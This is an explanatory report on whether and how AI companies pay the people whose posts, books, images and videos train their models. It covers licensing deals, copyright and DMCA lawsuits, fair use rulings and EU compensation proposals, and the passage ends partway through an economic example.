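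The clearest evidence of lost sales comes from stock images, which companies buy for uses such as brochures and websites. Liu cites a study of an online marketplace for these images. After the marketplace admitted AI-generated images, sales of the other images fell by 28%.

### Would the loss have happened anyway?

A photographer who lost 28% of her sales has clearly been harmed, but an AI company doesn't necessarily owe her money for her photographs, because they may not have been in any training set. To find out how much of a loss comes from the use of someone's work, we have to ask how much they would have lost if the company had built the same product without it.

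Suppose an illustrator earned $40,000 a year before image generators appeared and earns $25,000 now. A generator trained only on other people's pictures would have imitated her style less well and cut her income to $28,000. Training on her work then accounts for $3,000 of her $15,000 loss, and ordinary competition for the other $12,000. Only the $3,000 supports a claim to compensation for the use of her pictures. She may also deserve help with the other $12,000, but on the same grounds as an illustrator whose work no company copied.

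(She could also ask for a share of what her pictures added to the generator's earnings. That claim depends on her contribution, and she could make it even if she had lost nothing.)

Almost all of the singer's $200 loss comes from competition. She would lose just as much if the AI songs came from a model trained on licensed recordings or on music too old to be under copyright. Paying musicians for training data would not compensate a singer whose recordings were never used, but removing fraudulent plays from the royalty pool protects her too.

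In search, the harm usually comes from retrieval rather than training. Websites can block Google from training its Gemini models on their pages, but those pages can still appear in the overviews. Liu found that, before the new setting opened, when a site ranked in the top ten, the overviews cited it 40% of the time if it had blocked training and 47% of the time if it had blocked nothing.

Whether a website loses readers because Google used its page in an AI summary depends on how easily Google could have used another. Hundreds of sites explain how long to boil an egg, and each would lose about as many visitors if Google left it out of the summary. But if only one local reporter attended a council meeting, Google couldn't summarize it without her article, and people who wanted to know what happened would have to visit her site. She has a much better claim than the owner of an egg page, even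 if the egg page lost more readers.

Critics of AI companies can object that it is unfair to apply this test to one person at a time. As with the value of one page, a single volunteer's answers on Stack Overflow make almost no difference, but only because the company also copied everybody else's. The test might give a very different result for the whole archive, depending on how many programmers would have left for a model trained only on manuals, public code and exercises that software can check. In 2022 such a model would probably have been much less useful. Today it might be good enough to draw most of the same questions away from the forum. In that case, the use of all the volunteers' answers together would account for only a small part of the forum's current decline.

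## Who is paid for AI training data today, and how much?

AI companies have taken most of their training data from the web without paying, but they also buy some. The largest known payments go to companies that hold a lot of other people's work, such as Reddit, and few of these companies share the money with the people who did the work.

### Forums that sell their archives

Reddit has published more about its data sales than most sellers. In January 2024 it signed data licences worth $203.0 million, for terms of two to three years, according to a company filing that 9to5Mac quotes. Google's contract is worth about $60 million a year, a source told Reuters, whose report RTÉ carried. Google gets the archive and new posts as they appear, and can use them to train models and display Reddit discussions in its products.

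Reddit does not report its licensing income separately. It counts the money as "other revenue", which rose from $15.2 million in 2023 to $114.7 million in 2024 and $140.0 million in 2025, according to Reddit's *3. Revenue* (2026). The category also covers smaller items such as paid subscriptions. If those earned as much in 2025 as the whole category did in 2023, licensing brought in about $125 million, just under 6% of Reddit's revenue. After Google's $60 million, that leaves about $65 million from all the other customers, including OpenAI, whose fee Reddit does not state. (Sherwood News puts Reddit's licensing income for 2024 at more than $200 million, but that is far more than the whole category earned. It may be the total value of contracts that run for several years.)

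Reddit's users had written over 1 billion posts and 16 billion comments by the end of 2023, according to Reddit's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024). If Google's contract runs for three years, Google will pay about 1 cent per post or comment. A 30-word comment would take a minute to write and cost 6.4 cents at the speed and wage that Kandpal and Raffel assumed. Google is therefore paying about a sixth of what they would call the replacement cost, and it also gets three years of new posts.

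Reddit does not share this income with the people who wrote the posts. If it split $125 million equally among its 121 million daily users, each would get about $1 for the year. If it paid only the most active 1%, each of them would get about $100.

Reddit offered some users the chance to buy shares when it went public in 2024. Anyone who bought ten at the offer price of $34 and still held them at the end of July 2026, when they closed at about $141, had gained more than $1,000. But that gain was a return on their investment, so someone who had answered questions for ten years but couldn't spare $340 got nothing.

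Reddit may be losing more from Google's AI summaries than it earns from Google's fee. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that Reddit's executives were reconsidering the contract because the summaries were reducing the number of visitors to the site, according to StockStory's *Why Reddit (RDDT) Stock Is Trading Lower Today* (2026).

Google pays Reddit $15 million a quarter. Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*), so a 1.8% fall in ad revenue would cost it as much as Google pays. People who log in and use the app account for more than 80% of what Reddit earns from its audience, so casual visitors from search engines generate a smaller share of revenue than their share of the audience. Even so, if they generate nearly 20%, losing a tenth of them would cost Reddit up to $17 million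 a quarter. But ending the contract might not bring many of these readers back, as with websites that opt out of the summaries.

In addition to payment, Reddit's executives now want chatbots to name Reddit as the source when they use its posts and to send people to the site, according to The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026). The company's shares fell 21% in a day after it announced no new licences that summer.

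Reddit also plans to test a login-only version of its site, partly to keep AI companies from scraping it, according to *Reddit Is Going Login Only. Blame Google* (Vargas, 2026). A company that can't read the posts for free has more reason to buy them. But a login page would also turn away strangers looking for help, and a volunteer who wrote advice for anyone to read might mind that more than having the advice licensed to AI companies.

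Stack Overflow also sells data. ITPro's *If it would go away tomorrow, I wouldn't even notice it* names Google Cloud, OpenAI and Microsoft among the company's partners. Sherwood News reports that Stack Overflow's annual revenue has roughly doubled to $115 million since ChatGPT appeared, even though far fewer people now ask questions on the site. Most of that revenue comes from software for businesses, including an AI tool that draws on the site's old questions and answers, so data licensing must bring in less than half.

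Contributors published those answers under the same kind of free licence as Wikipedia's articles, so Stack Overflow, like Wikimedia Enterprise, is selling convenient access more than permission. A programmer who answered hundreds of questions in 2012 receives nothing from either the licences or the software.

### Publishers and picture libraries

Publishers usually control the rights to what they sell. In May 2024 News Corp, whose newspapers include The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, agreed to let OpenAI use its current and archived articles to answer users' questions and improve its products. The Journal reported that the deal could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. That is about $50 million a year, close to what Google pays Reddit, though News Corp supplies much less writing.

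The book publisher HarperCollins, which News Corp also owns, has shared licensing money with authors. In November 2024 it let some of its non-fiction authors choose whether an AI company could train on their older books for three years. The price was $5,000 a title, with half going to the author, according to the Authors Guild, which represents American writers.

A payment of $5,000 for a 70,000-word book is about 7 cents a word, or 33 times the replacement cost calculated by Kandpal and Raffel's method. It is also more than the roughly $3,000 per book that Anthropic agreed to pay to settle claims over pirated copies.

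The stock-image company Shutterstock sells its contributors' pictures to AI developers and pays part of the income into a Contributor Fund. Each contributor's share depends on how much of their work is in the collections the company sells. Bloomberg reported that Shutterstock earned $104 million from AI licensing in 2023.

If a third of that sum had gone to a million photographers, the average payment would have been about $35 for the year. A photographer with ten times the average number of pictures would have received about $350, regardless of the pictures' quality, because the fund pays for quantity.

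### Creators who sell their footage

Individual creators with a lot of video can earn more than this. Peter Hollens, who sings a cappella on YouTube, made $33,000 in a year by licensing about 1,000 hours of old videos, according to *The AI boom is turning old content into cash cows for creators* (Jones, 2025). Troveo, a Texas startup, labels the videos and finds buyers, who use the footage to train AI models that generate video. Hollens keeps the right to license the same videos to other companies.

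He expected licensing to bring in more that year than his YouTube advertising. But he now oversees several startups and posts only occasionally, so his advertising income comes mostly from old videos. The comparison would probably be very different for a creator who posts every week.

Troveo's chief executive, Marty Pesis, told Jones that the company had paid a handful of creators much more, over $1 million each. At Hollens's rate of $33 an hour, a creator would have to sell about 30,000 hours of video to earn that, for example by selling 5,000 hours six times. But Kameron Buckner, who makes videos about law and business, signed up with Troveo in June and had earned nothing by the end of October.

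Prices vary widely. EMARKETER, citing Bloomberg, reported in January 2025 that AI companies were paying $1 to $4 a minute for creators' unpublished footage. That is $60 to $240 per hour of footage, well above what Hollens received, possibly because companies can't scrape footage that was never published.

Aaron de Azevedo, who runs 20 YouTube channels, sold 30 terabytes of footage for about $9,000, according to The Star's *Google is training AI tools on YouTube videos. Creators aren't happy*. That is about $3 an hour if each hour of footage takes up 10 gigabytes (3,000 hours in total), or about $30 an hour if it takes up 100 gigabytes (300 hours).

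These prices put the known deals on a more common footing:

| What the company buys | Price | Price per unit | What the deal covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's posts (Google) | About $60 million a year | About 1 cent per existing post or comment over three years | Archive and new posts, for training and display |
| HarperCollins books | $5,000 per book | About 7 cents a word, half to the author | Older books, for three years of training |
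| Hollens's videos | $33,000 for about 1,000 hours | $33 an hour | Old videos, for training |
| Creators' unused footage | $1 to $4 a minute | $60 to $240 an hour | Unpublished video, for training |
| De Azevedo's footage | About $9,000 for 30 terabytes | Roughly $3 to $30 an hour | Existing video shared with an AI company |

Buyers of video seem to pay by length and technical quality rather than popularity. Hollens told Jones that a creator's worst takes are worth as much as the best. At his rate, a ten-minute video earns $5.50, the same as 2,500 views at the $2.20 per thousand in the coffee advertiser example. At $4 a minute it earns $40, the same as about 18,000 views. Licensing therefore suits somebody with hundreds of hours of video that few people watch, but adds little to the income of a creator whose videos each get a million views.

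This may be why successful creators show little interest. Reed Duchscher, who used to manage MrBeast, told Jones that anyone with more than $500,000 a year in revenue no longer cares about such schemes. Even so, he has negotiated about five Troveo deals, each worth tens of thousands of dollars.

Other creators would refuse any price for AI training. Miranda Webster, who films hiking trips, said she would happily take several thousand dollars from a guiding company that wanted to show her videos, but not from a company training AI. For creators like her, a market price does not determine whether a company that has already copied their videos owes them anything.

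### Google and YouTube's videos

YouTube creators can let outside companies train AI on their videos. The setting is off by default, and creators can choose which companies to allow, according to YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*. YouTube may then share all eligible videos on the channel with those companies, if all other rights holders have agreed.

Turning on the setting doesn't earn creators any money, and YouTube says it "isn't facilitating payments" between them and AI companies. Jones describes the setting as a way for creators to show they are open to offers, after which companies can contact them to negotiate. But according to YouTube's page, a creator who turns it on has already given permission, which leaves them in a poor position to ask for $33 an hour.

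Duchscher discussed the feature with about 50 creators and managers and found nobody interested. Morgan Gold, who makes videos about living on a farm, was willing to use it but saw no immediate reason to, because it offered neither guaranteed pay nor more viewers.

The setting does not apply to Google, so a creator's videos can still be used for AI training when it is off. Google trains its own video generator, Veo, on a selection of YouTube videos. Jones and The Star both report that creators get no separate payment for this and cannot opt out. EMARKETER writes that Google used part of YouTube's library under individual contracts, which does not fit those later accounts. YouTube's terms of service give the company and its affiliates a royalty-free licence to what people upload.

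YouTube spokesperson Jack Malon told The Star that the company had always used YouTube data to improve its systems, including the recommendations that help creators find viewers. A defender could add that the licence is part of a larger bargain in which creators get free hosting and 55% of the ad revenue. This defence is reasonable for training recommendation software, because better recommendations bring creators more viewers. It is weaker for training Veo, which can help other people make competing videos, and for channels outside the Partner Program, which get no ad revenue.

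Melissa Hunter, a consultant to family channels, started posting videos with her eight-year-old son in 2012. He is now an adult who opposes AI for environmental reasons, and she has made the videos private. She told The Star that Google can still see them and that she worries it used them to train Veo. She accepted YouTube's terms before anything like Veo existed, so she is in much the same position as the programmer whose forum answers ended up in a chatbot.

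Hollens's price of $33 an hour gives a rough idea of what Google might owe if it paid like an outside buyer. YouTube had more than 20 billion videos in April 2025. If they average five minutes, they contain about 1.7 billion hours, which would cost $55 billion, nearly as much as YouTube's revenue that year. If Google trained on 1% of the videos, it would owe $550 million, or about $180 for each of the 3 million creators in the Partner Program. Google has not said how many videos it uses, and a company buying millions of hours would pay less per hour than it would for the first thousand.

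### Is the market price a fair price?

These deals show that some AI companies will pay for training data. They also cast some doubt on Meta's argument that one book adds a negligible amount to a model, since another AI company was willing to pay $5,000 for one. But that company may have been paying for something besides the book's effect on its model, such as protection from lawsuits.

Suppose a company expects to earn an extra $10,000 by training on a book. If it could copy the book without permission and expected to pay $3,000 in damages and legal fees, it would pay at most $3,000 for a licence. If a court ruling raised that expected cost to $8,000, the author could ask for up to $8,000. If copying carried no risk, the company would not need to buy a licence.

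So a low price may only mean that copying is easy and carries little legal risk. A high price can also be a poor guide to a work's value, because a licence that settles a dispute over past copying may cost more than the work will ever earn. Both prices depend partly on how the buyer expects courts to rule.

Companies also pay more for text with clear rights. HarperCollins can offer a company hundreds of books with the authors' written consent. To get the same number of words from bloggers, the company would have to find and pay thousands of people, which could easily cost more than the posts are worth. So bloggers may get no offers even if their writing is just as useful.

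The sellers differ in bargaining power too. Reddit can threaten to put 17 billion posts and comments behind a login page, while Hollens has less leverage because an AI company can buy another singer's work instead. EMARKETER expects prices to fall if more creators offer their footage or AI companies make more synthetic video.

Finally, the known prices come only from completed deals. They leave out creators like Buckner, whose videos had not sold, and the much larger number of people who never received an offer. An average of these prices would overstate what a typical contributor could expect.

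Reddit's next contract with Google may be better evidence of value than the first, because Google has had more than two years to learn what the posts add to its products. At the end of 2025 Reddit had long-term contracts, mostly for licensing, that it expected to bring in $118.9 million in 2026 but only $24.8 million in 2027, so maintaining that income depends largely on renewals or new customers. If Google agrees to pay far more than $60 million a year, the posts were probably worth more to it than Reddit first charged. But StockStory points out that Google also has a reason to keep Reddit's posts away from its competitors, and it might pay extra for that even if the posts added little to its own models.

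## Does the law entitle contributors to payment?

A creator in the YouTube Partner Program has a contract and can sue if YouTube doesn't pay the 55% it promises. No general law in the United States makes a platform share its advertising revenue with anyone else. After AOL bought the news site The Huffington Post for $315 million in 2011, a group of its unpaid bloggers sued for $105 million, arguing that their posts had created much of the site's value. In *Tasini v. AOL* (2012), a federal judge in New York dismissed the case because the bloggers had known from the start that the site would not pay them.

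Copyright puts contributors in a stronger position. They own most of what they write, draw or film as soon as they make it, and other people usually need permission to copy it. But a contributor may have given that permission already, and American law allows some copying without it.

### What people agree to when they upload

Anyone who uploads a video gives YouTube a "worldwide, non-exclusive, royalty-free, sublicensable and transferable license" to use it, including by copying it and making new works from it. Because the licence is royalty-free, creators earn nothing from the licence itself. They keep their copyright and, because the licence is non-exclusive, can sell the same rights to someone else, as Peter Hollens did with his old videos.

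The licence also covers YouTube's affiliates, the other Alphabet companies. Google is relying on this to defend a lawsuit over Lyria 3, a model that generates 30-second songs from written requests, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Google moves to dismiss indie artists' Lyria 3 AI training lawsuit*. Independent musicians sued in March 2026. They allege that Google trained Lyria on 44 million clips and 280,000 hours of music without permission, Bloomberg Law's *Google Becomes Indie Artists' Fourth AI Music Copyright Target* (2026) reports. In its motion to dismiss, Google (2026) calls this an unsupported hypothesis, but argues that even if it is true, the licence "authorized the conduct alleged in the Complaint".

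To win, the musicians need the court to read the licence more narrowly. YouTube's American terms connect the licence to the service and to the business of YouTube and its affiliates. Someone who uploaded a song in 2012 could reasonably have taken that to mean running and promoting a video site. Google can answer that a music generator is part of its business too, and that the terms make no exception for uses nobody foresaw.

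Contributors won a similar argument in *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), when the US Supreme Court sided with freelance writers whose articles newspapers had put into electronic databases without asking. But those writers had never agreed to electronic use, whereas the musicians accepted terms broad enough to cover many uses, so on the wording alone Google probably has the better case. Google filed its reply in July 2026, leaving the decision to Judge Sunil Harjani (MLex, *Google files reply for dismissing musicians' US copyright claims over YouTube uploads*, 2026).

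Broad licences also make it harder for contributors to sue as a group. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Vast Copyright Licenses Could Complicate AI Class Suit* (2026) reports that, at a hearing in a separate case brought by authors and visual artists against Google, the judge questioned whether combining potentially thousands of claims would be practical. If Google holds different licences from different people, the court may have to examine each licence separately, and few contributors could afford to sue alone.

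### Why creators sue over digital locks

Apple, Snap and Amazon have no such licence from YouTube's creators. The owners of several channels have sued all three, alleging that the companies downloaded YouTube videos in bulk to train AI models that generate video. The lead claimant is Ted Entertainment, the company behind the channel h3h3 Productions. The others include Matt Fisher, who makes golf lessons, and the golf channel Golfholics.

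The plaintiffs rely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 law that bans bypassing technology that controls access to a copyrighted work. They could have sued for ordinary copyright infringement instead.

One reason is that an American creator has to register a work with the US Copyright Office before suing for infringement, but not before suing under Section 1201. Ted Entertainment's *Consolidated Class Action Complaint* acknowledges that most YouTube videos are unregistered. Section 1201 may also spare creators the argument about fair use, since the violation is bypassing the digital lock, whatever the company does with the video afterwards.

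The possible damages are another attraction. A court can award between $200 and $2,500 for each act of bypassing. The claimants found their videos in Panda-70M, a dataset derived from millions of YouTube videos, which they say Apple used. If each video counted as one act, they could receive:

| Claimant | Videos in Panda-70M | At $200 each | At $2,500 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ted Entertainment | 438 | $87,600 | $1,095,000 |
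| Golfholics | 62 | $12,400 | $155,000 |
| Matt Fisher | 8 | $1,600 | $20,000 |

If Ted Entertainment's 438 videos averaged ten minutes each, they would have sold for about $2,400 at the $33 an hour that Hollens received. The lowest award in the table is 36 times as much. The claimants also want to represent other creators, and every million videos would add at least $200 million to the award. But a court might count the acts differently, for example by treating one program's download of thousands of videos as a single act.

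The case against Apple depends on how YouTube delivers video. Each video file has its own address, separate from the web page's and hidden from the viewer. YouTube scrambles part of this address, and its player runs code to unscramble it, a system known as a rolling cipher. The address soon expires. If an internet connection requests too many videos, YouTube blocks it or makes the user pass a CAPTCHA, a test meant to be hard for software. The creators allege that Apple used a program called yt-dlp to pose as an ordinary viewer and kept changing its IP address to avoid the blocks.

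Apple (2026) replies that the videos were public, since anyone can watch them on YouTube without a password. Its lawyers compare YouTube to a museum's glass case, which lets everyone see a painting but stops them from photocopying it, unlike an opaque box, which stops anyone from seeing it.

Congress banned selling tools that defeat either kind of protection, but it banned using them only against technology that controls access, as Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs Inc* (2026) explains. If YouTube's measures only prevent copying, bypassing them does not break this law, even if the copying infringed copyright.

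The creators' best answer is a 2017 appeals court ruling against VidAngel, a company that bought films on DVD and decrypted them to get digital copies. The court held that VidAngel had bypassed an access control even though it could already watch the films on an ordinary player. Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Apple's Motion to Dismiss* (2026) argues that permission to stream a video likewise does not include access to the underlying file. The brief lists eight decisions that rejected arguments like Apple's about YouTube.

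Judges have since let several of these cases proceed. Judge Andre Birotte ruled against Snap on 19 August 2026, according to MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026). He found it plausible that YouTube controls access by making everyone use its streaming system. MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg allowed the case against Apple to proceed on 9 October. TikTok's owner, ByteDance, lost a similar motion that month, according to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.

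None of these rulings awards any money. At this stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so the creators still have to prove what the companies did.

That may be hardest against Amazon, which asked a Seattle court to dismiss the claims as "entirely speculative". Amazon argues that the creators have not linked its video model, Nova Reel, to particular datasets, according to Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'*. A company is harder to sue when it publishes less about its training data. Against Apple, the creators can cite a paper in which, they say, its researchers disclosed that they had used Panda-70M.

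An appeals court could also undo the creators' progress. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026) reports more than twenty lawsuits of this kind by May 2026 and describes a pending appeal by Yout, a company whose software downloads YouTube videos. If the appeals court in New York decides that YouTube's measures don't control access, similar claims there would probably fail. Courts in California, where the creators sued Apple and Snap, would not have to follow that ruling.

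The theory does little to help someone with an ordinary blog. Many websites use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away, but a crawler can ignore it. In December 2025 a New York judge compared such a file to a "keep off the grass" sign and dismissed a publisher's claim that OpenAI had violated section 1201 by ignoring one (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*).

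Reddit has had more success with its claim that companies got past Google's CAPTCHAs and bot detection to scrape Reddit posts from search results. A judge let most of the claim go ahead in July 2026, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). But if Reddit wins damages, it has no obligation to share them with the people who wrote the posts.

### Is training fair use?

A company that copied a work without breaking a digital lock can still face an infringement claim. Its main defence in the United States is fair use. Judges consider why the defendant copied the work, what kind of work it is, how much the defendant took, and how the copying affects the market for the original. They are more likely to excuse "transformative" copying, which serves a new purpose.

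In June 2025 two federal judges in California applied this test to AI training within days of each other. In a case against Anthropic, William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use because the model learned from them to produce something different. The authors who sued had complained that AI would generate competing books. Alsup answered that this was no different from complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books.

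Judge Vince Chhabria, hearing a similar case against Meta, rejected the comparison because teaching schoolchildren to write does not let one person produce vast numbers of competing works in a few minutes. He thought that AI could flood the market and weaken the incentive to write, and that training without permission would therefore often be illegal. But he ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm. His decision binds only those authors, so others can sue with better evidence.

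Both judges declined to count the loss of a licence fee for training as harm to the market, which hurts contributors. An author loses that fee only if the law entitles her to it, so treating the loss as a reason to require payment would be circular. The $5,000 that one AI company paid for a HarperCollins book is therefore weak legal evidence that other companies must pay.

ROSS Intelligence used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool for lawyers. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that this was not fair use, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). The court also distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, so it left open whether a company can train a chatbot on other people's work.

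The ruling may still help some contributors more than others. ROSS was trying to win Westlaw's customers. A website that loses readers to an AI summary of its pages could argue that it faces the same kind of competition. A novelist would find that harder to show, because few people read a chatbot's answer instead of a particular novel.

The question was also unsettled in California. At a hearing in October 2026, the judge in a case about song lyrics called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Part of the problem was that she could not get clear answers about which kinds of Anthropic's outputs were at issue. A company might therefore have a good defence for training on a song but a poor one for a chatbot that prints the lyrics.

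### What Anthropic paid for

The largest payment so far came from Alsup's case, even though he had ruled that training was fair use. He also found that Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies of books to build a permanent library, and refused to excuse it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, The Rio Times reports.

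The settlement covers about 482,000 books and pays roughly $3,100 a book before lawyers' fees. Many authors have to split their share with a publisher. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each infringed work, depending partly on whether the infringement was wilful. For 482,000 books, damages could range from about $360 million to $72 billion, so Anthropic had good reason to avoid a trial regardless of how much the books had added to its models.

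A company that wants to avoid such a bill can buy the books. Anthropic also did this. It bought millions of printed copies, removed the bindings and scanned the pages, and Alsup ruled that the scanning was fair use. Under his ruling, a company could pay only a few dollars for a novel it trains on, and most of that might go to a bookshop. The author earns the usual royalty if the copy is new and nothing if it is second-hand.

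The number of eligible books is also much smaller than the number of copies, because many copies were duplicates and the settlement covered only books registered with the Copyright Office in time. An author whose book was not registered in time received nothing for the same act of piracy.

### Can competition law help?

Competition authorities can act without deciding who owns a copyright, because they judge whether a company abuses its power over the people it deals with. In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into how Google uses other people's work for AI. It is examining whether publishers can refuse to appear in Google's AI summaries without losing ordinary search traffic, and whether YouTube creators can refuse to let Google train AI on their videos. It is also concerned that Google does not compensate either group appropriately.

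The investigation also covers Google's rivals. YouTube's rules forbid other AI developers from training on its videos without permission, while Google trains on them itself. The creators' lawsuits could strengthen this advantage. If the creators win against Apple and Snap but the musicians lose to Google, outside companies will have to pay creators for YouTube videos, but Google, the largest user of their work, will still get it free.

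An investigation of this kind has no deadline, and the Commission took almost seven years to reach a decision on Google's shopping service. If the Commission finds an abuse, it can fine Google and order it to change its terms. The fine would go to the public budget, but the finding would make it easier for publishers and creators to claim damages in national courts.

The UK has moved faster, though on a narrower problem. In October 2025 its Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules specifically for the company. The regulator's order led to a Google setting that lets publishers opt out of AI summaries but gives them no right to be paid. The setting does not help YouTube creators who object to Google's video generator.

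### Who has a usable claim now?

Authors and publishers with registered books have the strongest claims, particularly if a company used pirated copies. They are the only large group of contributors to have won substantial compensation from an AI company through the courts. Record companies and music publishers are well placed too, because they own large catalogues and can pay for years of litigation.

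YouTube creators have a promising claim against outside companies that scraped their videos, but no court has yet awarded them damages. Their position against Google is much weaker unless a court reads YouTube's licence narrowly or the European Commission intervenes.

An illustrator can object to a company copying her pictures for training, and damages could be substantial if she registered the pictures in time. But copyright doesn't protect a style. If a generator produces new pictures that look like hers without copying any particular one, the law treats it much like a human imitator, even if she loses most of her clients to the imitations.

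People who post comments and answers have the least to gain. A Reddit user owns the copyright in a long post but has licensed it to Reddit, which can sell it to Google. Wikipedia's editors chose a licence that allows commercial use. The programmer who answered questions on a forum in 2012 could register her answers now and sue an AI company for copying them, but she would have to defeat the fair use defence. Because she registered late, she could recover only her actual losses and any profit the company made from her answers. If each answer is worth about as much as the web page in the earlier example, she would recover about 11 cents per answer.

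## Would making AI companies pay leave contributors better off?

Most contributors have no legal claim worth pursuing against an AI company, so some politicians and campaigners want new rules that would make the companies pay. The proposals differ in who collects the money and who can refuse to take part. Economists have also found that paying creators for training data can cause them to lose their customers.

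### Who would pay whom?

AI companies already negotiate individual licenses with owners of large amounts of work, such as Reddit and News Corp, and the seller decides whether to share the money with contributors. A ban on training without permission would make such deals more common, but not everyone would get one. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) argues that licensing cannot cover most of the material that models learn from, because deals happen between the largest developers and the largest owners.

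Publishers and record labels, rather than authors, often own the copyright. Rijo (2026) describes research on this problem in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*. If a publisher licenses a book to an AI company for $5,000 and its contract gives the author 10% of licensing income, the author gets $500, compared with $2,500 under HarperCollins's even split. One remedy is a residual right, which entitles authors to payment even after they transfer their copyright.

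Website owners could also charge AI companies a small fee each time a crawler requests a page, and withhold the page if the company doesn't pay. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects many websites, began testing such a system in July 2025. Suppose a blog has 500 pages and five AI companies each fetch every page once a month at half a cent per page. The blogger would earn $12.50 a month without negotiating with anyone.

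Charging for crawling would work better for retrieval than for training because, as with a charge on Wikipedia's bot traffic, companies would owe nothing for pages they had already copied. They could also avoid the charge by disguising their crawlers as readers. People who post on Reddit or YouTube don't control the website, so the platform would set the charge and keep the money unless it chose to share it.

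Under a collective licence, one organisation negotiates for many owners, collects the money and divides it. Cafés already pay for music this way, because they could not negotiate with every songwriter. Owners can stay out of a voluntary scheme, but they cannot refuse under a statutory licence, because the law lets companies use the work without asking as long as they pay.

A levy is closer to a tax. Companies pay a percentage of some measure of their business into a fund, and the people running it don't need to know what the companies copied. The last option is a data union, an organisation that bargains for many contributors and can ask them all to withhold their work if a company won't pay.

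| Scheme | Who pays | Who collects | How the money is divided | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licence | The AI company that wants the work | The owner, often a publisher or platform | By contract | In use, mainly for large owners |
| Charge per crawl | The company that runs the crawler | The website | By pages fetched | In testing since 2025 |
| Collective or statutory licence | AI companies that use the work | A collecting society | By the society's rules | Under discussion in the EU |
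| Levy | AI companies that sell access to models | A public or central fund | By fixed shares for different groups | Proposed in the EU |
| Data union | Companies that reach a deal with it | The union | As members decide | Mostly an idea |

### What Europe is considering

EU law lets AI companies copy publicly available work for automated analysis unless the owner has opted out in a suitable form. If the owner hasn't opted out, the law doesn't require the companies to pay.

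In March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution that would change this. *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) calls for voluntary collective licences in each sector, open to individual creators as well as companies. Parliament also wants the European Commission to look for a way to pay for past uses, and to consider making AI companies compensate news outlets whose readers and revenue they "demonstrably divert".

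The resolution is not a law, and normally only the European Commission can propose one. In its reply, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), the Commission promises to "explore" licensing measures but does not commit to any scheme. It then held a consultation that closed on 3 November, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

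National governments have since pressed it to act. On 17 November, Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that eleven countries backed a call for reform. Three days later, Hesse (2026) counted fifteen in *KI und Urheberrecht*, including France, Poland and Spain. On 3 December, Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported that thirteen countries wanted to require AI companies to pay creators.

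Germany has suggested charging AI companies when their models' output competes directly with human work, according to *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026). Creators who allow training would receive royalties through collecting societies, and those who opt out would negotiate for themselves. This could help an illustrator who has lost clients to an image generator, but Germany has not settled how to calculate the fee or what counts as direct competition.

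Open Future's levy would go further. Any company selling access to a model trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of its EU revenue from those sales, wherever it trained the model. Most of the money would go to creators and other rights holders, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. Libraries, museums, public broadcasters and open knowledge projects would get a fixed share too.

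In return, owners could no longer opt out of training on work that anyone can read. They could still put it behind a paywall and license it separately, but the illustrator who would never have agreed to training would then have to hide her portfolio from the clients she wanted to attract. Removing the opt-out also conflicts with the Parliament's resolution, which says that owners must remain free to refuse and opposes a global licence in return for a flat-rate payment.

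### How payment can cost creators their customers

Shutterstock's customers can buy photographers' pictures or generate new ones with AI trained on them. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models such a platform and finds that compulsory payment raises creators' income but can eliminate weaker creators' sales.

Their platform has two creators, one better than the other, and customers with different tastes. Suppose 1,000 customers are spread evenly along a line between the two creators' styles, and each buys at most one picture. The weaker creator's picture is worth $4 to someone who likes exactly her style, and the stronger creator's picture is worth $8 to someone who likes exactly hers. Either picture is worth $1 less for each tenth of the line between the customer's taste and the creator's style. The AI can match every taste,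 but its quality is the average of the two creators', so an AI picture is worth $6 to everyone.

Each creator receives half the revenue from her own sales. Staying on the platform costs the weaker creator $120 and the stronger one $240. (In the paper's units, the creators' qualities are 0.4 and 0.8, the AI's quality before training on their work is 0, the creators' share is 50% and the cost parameter is 0.03. The paper's conditions for both creators to be in business before the AI arrives require a cost parameter of at most 0.0375 and a quality ratio below about 2.41, so the example qualifies.)

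First, suppose the platform doesn't have to pay for training. It keeps the full $6 from each AI picture but only half the price of a creator's picture, so it would like customers to switch to AI pictures. But if the weaker creator can't cover her costs, she will leave and withdraw her pictures from the training data. The AI would then suit fewer tastes, and the platform would earn less than it did before it had the AI.

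Because the platform needs the creator's data, it charges $3.26 for creators' pictures, the highest price at which she stays. She sells about 74 and earns $120, which just covers her costs. At $3.50 she would sell only 50, earn $87.50 and leave.

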